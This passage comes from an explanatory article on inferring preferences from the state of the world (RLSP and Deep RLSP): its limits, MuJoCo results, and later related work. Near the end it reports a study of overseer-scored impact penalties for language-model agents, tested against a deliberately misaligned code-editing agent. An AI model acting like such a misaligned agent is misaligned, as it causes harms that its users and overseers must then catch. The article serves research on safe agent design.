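The horizon *T*, the number of steps for which RLSP assumes Alice has been acting, needs more care. The researchers varied *T* while keeping the true number of steps and the robot's own horizon fixed. They used the uniform prior again because, when the robot knows the past state but has the wrong *T*, there is often no sequence of actions that connects that state to the current one.

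Performance fell when *T* was too short. If Alice took only one or two actions before the robot arrived, those actions could have served many goals, so the robot remains unsure what she wants.

When the robot assumed too long a *T*, it still learned what to avoid, but its inferences about tasks got worse. A robot that believes Alice had 100 steps in the orchard and picked two apples will conclude that she doesn't much care for apples, because she could have picked many more. In the battery world, the state of the train showed that it had received its battery two steps earlier. If Alice had 100 steps, she must have waited until the 98th to put the battery in, and hardly any reward function would lead her to do that.

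In these worlds, as the error in *T* grew, the robot's performance declined towards what it would have earned from the specified reward alone, but never below it. Shah and colleagues warned that this might not hold in real homes, where people follow long plans made up of smaller ones. A robot that looks back over only part of a plan might infer something bad, especially if it also knows little about the past state. Shah and colleagues didn't know whether this would be a problem.

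Choosing one *T* for a whole house is also difficult because objects can arrive at different times. The carpet may have been there for ten years and the vase since yesterday. If *T* is long enough to suit the carpet, the robot will assume the vase has survived ten years of people walking past it, unless its model also covers when things arrive.

### Where the assumptions fail

In the far-away vase test, Alice had no opportunity to affect the vase. The same is true of people and much of the universe. Shah gave the example of quasars, which people couldn't rearrange even if they wanted to. Their current state therefore contains no information about how anyone would like them to be.

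The air is a more serious example because people have a very strong preference for an atmosphere with oxygen, but nobody put the oxygen there. People like this atmosphere because they evolved in it. Shah and colleagues wrote that the atmosphere meets this preference in spite of human action, so RLSP would not infer it. Shah added that the method might even infer that people want more carbon dioxide, since they have been adding it to the air. In the paper, Shah and colleagues called the problem minor for household robots and possibly important for more capable systems. An impact penalty would do better here, provided the system's model of the world included the air.

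An error in the robot's model of the dynamics can also reverse the sign of an inferred preference. Suppose the robot can tell a dusty vase from a clean one but doesn't know that dust settles by itself. It would then conclude that Alice made the vase dusty, and infer that she wants it that way. The robot can't learn the dynamics from the observed state, because a single state doesn't show how things change. It would have to learn them by acting, and revise its estimate of Alice's preferences as it learned.

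Shah was not very worried about this requirement. How dust behaves is a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's values, so a capable AI system should learn it for the same reasons it learns other facts.

Shah found it harder to say whether good features, which keep RLSP from settling on a reward that just favors the observed state, are more like facts or values. Some ways of dividing up the world seem natural enough that any capable system would arrive at them, but he acknowledged that they may seem natural only because people use them. He hoped to find out by having a system learn its own features in more realistic settings, such as the simulated robots to which Lindner and colleagues later applied the method.

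Hand-written features also make the gridworlds weaker evidence about side effects. The original difficulty was that a designer can't list everything a robot might damage, but a designer who writes a feature for the number of broken vases has already thought of broken vases. RLSP only saves that designer from having to decide whether breakage is good or bad, and how much it matters. This still helps, because the designer can include a long list of features without judging any of them, and RLSP will give many of the irrelevant ones a weight near zero, as it did with the position of the train.

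The model of Alice has a flaw that the researchers noticed only when the project was nearly finished. RLSP assumes that she was working towards a deadline, which was the moment the robot arrived. If the robot arrives the day before she moves house, it finds her living room full of boxes and may infer that she likes living among boxes, when she has only packed for the move. Shah said there was no good reason for the assumption. The team had taken it from maximum causal entropy IRL, where it is more reasonable because the robot watches a demonstration that ends. The algorithm worked well enough that they didn't redo the mathematics with an Alice who carries on living there after the robot arrives.

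RLSP also assumes that one person with fixed preferences produced the observed state. The real world was shaped by billions of people who want different things. A shared kitchen may be arranged in a way that none of its users would have chosen, or the way its most stubborn user prefers. A single person's preferences also change. Shah cited the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong's view that human values are underdefined, changeable and open to manipulation.

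Finally, people leave things undone. Alice may have a messy bedroom because she has been busy all month, although she would love to have it tidy. In RLSP the reward depends only on the state of the room, so the only drawback to picking up a sock is the time it takes. If the features include whatever has kept her busy, such as being at her desk, the robot can explain the mess by the time she spent working. If they don't, the robot treats her as having had the month free, and the most likely explanation is that she doesn't mind the mess or even prefers it. Shah concluded more generally that a system without a good model of how people fall short can't do better than they have done.

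### Inference or penalty?

Shah compared the two approaches using three properties one might want in an impact penalty. It should prevent every catastrophe, whatever reward the system is pursuing. It should still let the system do what people want, for at least some reward. And its design should not depend on human values. He doubted that relative reachability or attainable utility preservation could meet the first two together. A light penalty would allow some catastrophes, a heavy one would block useful work, and he expected anything in between to do some of both.

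Inferring preferences gives up the third requirement to do better on the second. The clearest evidence from the tests is the hard battery problem, where the robot used up something irreplaceable because Alice would have wanted it to. But the researchers built all five worlds around a person who had been acting on her preferences. Shah explained that they had not run RLSP on the existing test worlds for relative reachability because nobody in those worlds had been arranging anything, so RLSP would very probably have failed. He thought a much improved version, with good features and a realistic setting, would solve most of them, but nobody had built that version when he wrote.

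In the online discussion of the paper, one commenter was puzzled to see it compared with impact penalties, which are mainly meant to prevent catastrophe, and asked what would prevent catastrophe in a system that used RLSP. Shah replied that he had not meant to offer a drop-in replacement. He wanted to prevent some bad outcomes and learn more about what people want without asking more of them. If pressed, he would make RLSP one part of a system that follows human norms, which would keep it from doing anything too extreme, but he acknowledged that RLSP solved none of the theoretical problems with such systems. He thought the paper's observation was important but had no account of how it would lead to safe AI.

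The same commenter asked how the method would compare with recording the behavior of large numbers of people for months or years and applying IRL to the recordings. Over the same period, Shah expected the recordings to work better because they contain far more data. The commenter pointed out that RLSP can look further back with little extra effort, while recording for longer is expensive. Shah still favored the recordings because small errors in the dynamics, the features or the available actions would cause large errors in RLSP's answer, and he guessed that IRL on recordings would be less fragile. He thought RLSP's reward might do less harm if a system single-mindedly maximized it, because it mostly favors keeping things as they are, but he expected both methods to give bad results in that case.

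Another commenter doubted that the robot needed to simulate the past. People's surroundings are unusually orderly, and most accidents make them less so, so a robot could estimate how much disorder an action would cause and how hard it would be to put things back. It would walk around a porcelain vase, which nobody can easily reassemble, and take less care around a cheap plastic one with a spare in the storeroom. The commenter acknowledged that a cluttered desk may be orderly to its owner, and that a vase may have sentimental value that a robot could discover only by simulating the distant past.

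Shah answered that this was an impact penalty by another name. He argued that nearly everything people want done is irreversible or creates disorder, and the same is true of many things they don't care about, so a robot that avoided disorder would also avoid a great deal of useful work. He cared more that preferences could be extracted from the state of the world than about the method, and he thought simulating the past was probably not the best one.

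The discussion then turned to order that no person created, such as ice crystals and anthills. A robot could leave those alone too unless somebody told it otherwise, but that rule conflicts with a job like clearing snow from a street, since every snowflake is unique and clearing the street destroys them. One reply suggested that simulating the past might help after all, by showing when the differences between snowflakes matter to people, as they might to someone photographing snowflakes but not to someone shoveling snow.

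## What has been built on the idea, and how widely is the example cited?

RLSP has to store values for every possible state, so it can't handle a robot whose joints move continuously. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues published Deep RLSP, which extends the method beyond gridworlds. It uses neural networks to generate plausible pasts instead of summing over every possible past.

### How Deep RLSP simulates the past

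Simulating the future takes a policy, which picks an action, and the dynamics, which turn that action into a new state. Deep RLSP learns a reversed version of each. The inverse policy guesses which action Alice has just taken, given the state she ended up in. The inverse dynamics model then guesses what the state was before that action. By alternating between the two, the robot works its way back from the observed state to a possible past state. Each guess depends only on what came immediately afterwards, so the probability of a whole past is a product over the *T* steps back from the observed state:

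$$\prod_{k=1}^{T} \pi^{\leftarrow}(a_{-k} \mid s_{1-k})\; P^{\leftarrow}(s_{-k} \mid a_{-k}, s_{1-k})$$

Here π with a backward arrow is the inverse policy, and *P* with a backward arrow is the inverse dynamics model.

The robot has no recordings of Alice to learn these models from, so it generates its own training data in a simulator. It first tries out actions, usually at random, and trains the inverse dynamics model on the results. As its estimate of the reward function changes, it keeps retraining a Boltzmann-rational policy to pursue the estimated reward. It runs this policy forwards and trains the inverse policy to predict each action from the state that followed.

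Deep RLSP also learns its features, using a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each state into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the state from them. These numbers are the features. The reward is still a weighted sum of them, because one observed state doesn't contain enough information to determine which features the robot should construct.

Each update of the weights has three steps:

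1. The robot simulates *T* steps backwards from the observed state and adds up the features along the way.
2. From the past state it has reached, it simulates *T* steps forwards with the current policy and adds up the features again.
3. It raises the weights of features that were more common in the backward simulation and lowers the weights of those that were more common in the forward one.

The robot begins with a horizon of one step and lengthens it whenever the two simulations nearly match. Lindner and colleagues found this gradual increase crucial because errors in the learned models build up over long simulations.

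In RLSP, *T* is the time Alice has spent in the room, and a wrong value can spoil the inference. Deep RLSP avoids this problem by training its inverse models on many kinds of trajectories, not just those that begin in a known past state exactly *T* steps earlier. As a result, it can't use information about where Alice started. Lindner and colleagues gave the example of Alice walking out of San Francisco airport, where a robot should infer a different flight if she is known to have set out from New York rather than Tokyo. Without such information, the algorithm could also infer a past in which Alice did nothing and the room was always as it is now, though this did not happen in their tests. Deep RLSP also leaves out the part of the vase argument in which an intact vase is stronger evidence the longer Alice has been walking past it.

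### Tests on simulated robots

The researchers first tested Deep RLSP in the 2019 gridworlds, keeping the hand-written features. It produced the desired behavior in every world where exact RLSP had.

The researchers then tested Deep RLSP in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with three standard bodies: a pole to be balanced, a two-legged "half-cheetah" and a one-legged hopper. An expert policy trained on the true reward took Alice's place. Deep RLSP inferred a reward from 1, 10 or 50 snapshots of the expert in action. The researchers trained a new policy on this reward and measured how much of the true reward it earned.

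They compared it with two other methods. AverageFeatures ignores the past and simply rewards the robot for states whose features resemble those of the snapshots. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) is an established method for copying behavior, and it also received the expert's action and the next state for each snapshot. The results for 10 snapshots, averaged over three runs with different random seeds, were as follows, with standard errors in brackets:

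| Task | Expert | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, forward | 13,236 | 6,917 (421) | 6,245 (2,352) | −296 (172) |
| Cheetah, backward | 13,361 | 7,917 (249) | 12,829 (651) | −283 (45) |
| Pole balancing | 1,000 | 335 (333) | 3 (1) | 1,000 (0) |
| Hopper, run ends at a fall | 3,274 | 47 (21) | 159 (126) | 813 (200) |
| Hopper, run continues with a penalty | 3,363 | 2,998 (62) | 3,103 (64) | 784 (229) |

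When the cheetah ran forward, Deep RLSP got about half the expert's return. Its lead over AverageFeatures was much smaller than AverageFeatures' standard error, so three runs aren't enough to tell which method is better. With a single snapshot, AverageFeatures had the higher average, 6,466 against 4,591, but the errors were again large. AverageFeatures was clearly better at running backward, where it came within 4% of the expert's return and Deep RLSP reached only 59%.

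The baseline probably does so well because the snapshots include joint speeds as well as positions. A cheetah in mid-run is already moving fast in the right direction, so a robot that imitates it will run. Lindner and colleagues concluded that a single state specifies this task very well, even for a method with almost no information about the dynamics.

In pole balancing, one Deep RLSP run kept the pole up and the other two dropped it almost at once. We can infer this because the three scores can't be negative and their standard error is about as large as their mean, so one run must account for nearly the whole total. The researchers also added recordings of an expert to the training data for this task, because the pole falls so quickly under random actions that the inverse dynamics model never learned what a balanced pole looks like.

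The two hopper rows show the same policies scored in different ways. Deep RLSP's hopper hopped but often fell forward, which ended the run. GAIL's hopper stood still or toppled slowly, so it collected more reward before the run ended. When falls did not end the run, Deep RLSP scored far higher than GAIL, though slightly below AverageFeatures.

### Balancing from one snapshot

A second experiment used behavior for which nobody had written a reward. The researchers ran an algorithm that discovers distinct skills on its own and kept the two cheetah skills that were not forms of running: moving forward in big leaps, and balancing on the front leg while moving slowly forward.

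From one snapshot of the balancing cheetah, Deep RLSP learned to balance on the front leg and edge forward in small jumps. Its movement was more erratic than the original, and it sometimes dropped back to its feet or fell over. The researchers suspected that this was due to the short horizon, which they had to keep to 10 steps or fewer because of errors in the inverse dynamics model. The policies from AverageFeatures looked nothing like the original skill. GAIL learned a different way to balance, on the front leg and head, from one snapshot, but not from 10 or 50.

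Leaping was harder to learn. One snapshot produced erratic hops, and it took 50 to match the original fairly closely. Lindner and colleagues thought the balancing snapshot was more informative because its low joint speeds ruled out a cheetah in the middle of a flip, whereas a cheetah in the air could be doing many different jumps. They made these comparisons by watching videos because their attempt to measure similarity was inconclusive.

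A robot doesn't need to simulate the past when the observed state already shows most of what the person wants, as with a running cheetah. Simulation helped when the robot had to work out how someone reached a state and stayed there. It also helped in the gridworlds, where AverageFeatures failed several tasks. A robot that rewards any resemblance to the observed state can't tell what Alice arranged from what she couldn't control, so it would preserve the dust as well as the vase.

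The MuJoCo tests provide little evidence about the vase example because the snapshots showed an expert in the middle of a task, with no surroundings to protect or damage. Lindner and colleagues said Deep RLSP could also be used to avoid side effects, but their work with simulated robots focused on behavior that is hard to specify. They reported that the inverse models were difficult to train and that the method needs more computation than imitation from full demonstrations. They hoped better representation learning would make the models easier to train.

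### The room as a choice

Jeon and colleagues took the idea in a more theoretical direction. They argue that many kinds of human behavior amount to choosing from a set of options, even when nobody presents the options. For example, a person who switches a robot off could have left it running. Their formula applies this argument to the observed state by treating it as a choice among all possible states. They give the example of a row of shoes at an entrance. Somebody lined the shoes up, so their position is evidence of what that person wanted.

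They illustrated the inference with a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet shows no sign of being walked on, people must have been avoiding it, and the robot should too. In their small example, the observed state narrowed down the possible rewards as much as a physical correction or a spoken instruction did.

The advantage of this view is that the robot can combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities:

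$$P(c_1, \dots, c_n \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i \mid r)$$

Each *c* is one choice, such as a demonstration or the state of a room, and *r* is the reward function. The formula assumes that, once the reward is fixed, the choices are independent. This assumption is doubtful when one choice is the state of a room and another is a request, because what Alice asks for depends on how the room looks. If the floor is clean, she won't ask anyone to sweep it, however much she likes clean floors.

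Jeon and colleagues also warned that a robot can be wrong about options it never sees. When a robot infers preferences from the state of the world, the danger is that it will include options the person didn't have. If it thought Alice could have chosen the weather, it would take a sunny day as evidence that she likes sunshine.

### The observed state as a prior

In his 2020 dissertation, Shah returned to the conflict between the inferred reward and the request. He called the inferred reward's tendency to favor the observed state "status quo bias." To let the robot combine the inferred reward with other evidence, the dissertation places the robot in a model where it must maximize a reward function that only the human knows. Looking at the state of the world, like asking a question, then helps the robot learn that function. What the robot learns from the state becomes a prior, a starting belief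 that it can revise as it interacts with the human. In the 2019 tests, the robot instead added a fixed inferred reward to the specified one.

The three-step vase example shows the difference. After finding the vase whole, the robot was 80% sure that Alice wanted it whole, 18% sure she was indifferent and 1.5% sure she wanted it broken. Suppose she now asks the robot to break up the vase for a mosaic, and that an Alice who wanted it whole would ask this by mistake one time in 100, an indifferent Alice one time in 10, and an Alice who wanted it broken nine times in 10. The probability that she wants the vase whole then drops to 20%, so the robot has good reason to do as she asks, or at least to check with her.

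A prior can also be too strong. If Alice had been in the room for ten steps, the robot would have started out 99.8% sure that she wanted the vase whole. The same request would lower this only to 98%, so the robot would conclude that she had misspoken. That might be reasonable if the model of Alice were right, but the robot's confidence depends on assumptions about her behavior, the dynamics and the horizon that could all be wrong.

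### Who cites the 2019 paper

The paper's clearest influence is on reward learning. The papers on Deep RLSP and implicit choice cite it, as does Krasheninnikov and colleagues' paper on combining conflicting rewards. Each of these three shares at least one author with the original. The later *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) also cites it.

Citations of the paper are easy to miscount. *Inferring Implicit Goals* lists it under its workshop title but gives the venue as ICLR, where it appeared under a new title. Shah, Abbeel and Dragan published another paper in 2019, with Noah Gundotra, about learning human biases, and that is the "Shah et al., 2019" that Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) repeatedly cite in *Supervised Reward Inference*.

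Schwarzer and colleagues' work is relevant to RLSP because RLSP assumes that Alice is Boltzmann-rational. They review evidence that a wrong model of human behavior almost always leads to a wrong reward, and that with continuous actions a tiny error in the model can cause an enormous error in the reward. They train a network on examples of behavior for which the reward is known, so they don't have to choose a model.

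The broken vase example is older than the 2019 argument, and researchers on side effects have used it mainly in connection with impact penalties, so its appearance in an AI safety paper doesn't show that the 2019 argument influenced that paper. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) surveyed research on side effects in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*. They attributed side effects to models that leave out parts of the environment, and considered such omissions inevitable in complex settings. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) reviewed impact penalties and found that the baseline, the measure of deviation and the strength of the penalty were all difficult to choose in practice.

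Recent papers continue to build on the penalties. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) takes its baseline from Krakovna and Turner. Its agent imagines various situations, estimates how each action would affect their value compared with doing nothing, and is penalized for the average loss. Turner's original penalty also applied to gains.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) cites Amodei, Krakovna and Turner for research on "broken or unreachable objects", but does not cite the 2019 paper. Yang and colleagues study a side effect on people instead. They placed an assistant, the user it serves and a bystander in randomly generated five-by-five grids, and measured how much the bystander's actions influenced what happened next. The bystander had less influence than with an assistant that acted at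 random in 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective.

The highest and lowest rates both came from an assistant that could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. It reduced the bystander's influence in 96% of grids when it inferred the user's goal and pursued it, and in 27% when it tried to give the user as much control over the future as possible. Inferring one person's goal can therefore make an assistant worse for everyone else. RLSP has a related weakness, because it attributes the whole state of a shared room to one person. Lindner and colleagues expected shared settings to require new algorithms.

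Impact penalties are probably popular partly because researchers can add them to almost any test environment, while RLSP needs one where somebody has already been acting. Readers may also learn of the observation behind RLSP through the more general theory of implicit choice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), for example, cites Jeon and colleagues.

### Household robots that learn from arrangements

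Robotics researchers now use a similar kind of evidence for a different purpose. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025), a robot has to put new objects on the shelves and other surfaces of a partly arranged home without asking the user where they go. It uses earlier observations of the user arranging objects and the current locations of objects in the home. The researchers note that this is particularly difficult when a user would accept several places for the same object.

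*EgoAsk* (2026) describes inferring preferences from the state of the world as one branch of a wider effort to teach robots about people's belongings. Some methods infer placement rules from a few examples, and others combine an object's history with the user's actions to predict when the user will need it next. A household robot may also have to know who owns an object and whether it has emotional value, and the object's position on a shelf may not reveal either.

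This work's resemblance to the 2019 paper doesn't show that the paper influenced it. The inference is also easier in one respect, because a mug rarely gets onto a shelf unless somebody puts it there. A robot can therefore often treat the mug's position as a human choice without simulating the past. That shortcut doesn't work for an intact vase, which may be whole only because nobody went near it.

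### Penalties for language-model agents

Researchers have also adapted impact penalties to agents built on language models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) modifies attainable utility preservation by replacing its auxiliary reward functions with overseers, which can be smaller models or anything else that scores actions. The penalty for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for a cautious default, such as doing nothing.

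The method also adjusts how heavily the penalty counts, a number that the designers of impact penalties and of RLSP had to tune. The weight λ changes after every action:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here ℓ is the harm the last action did, on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the rate of harm the user will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The agent becomes more cautious after a harmful action and less cautious after a harmless one. Overman and Bayati tested this on code-editing tasks with a deliberately misaligned agent, and on text-based games that record ethical violations. In both, the rate of violations stayed close to the target.

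This way of setting the weight works only if something reports the harm after each action. *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the 2026 test of email and ticketing agents, similarly needed researchers to list the permitted changes for every task. A code repository or an inbox also reflects the work of the people who use it, but neither method asks the agent to infer from that work which changes those people would mind.
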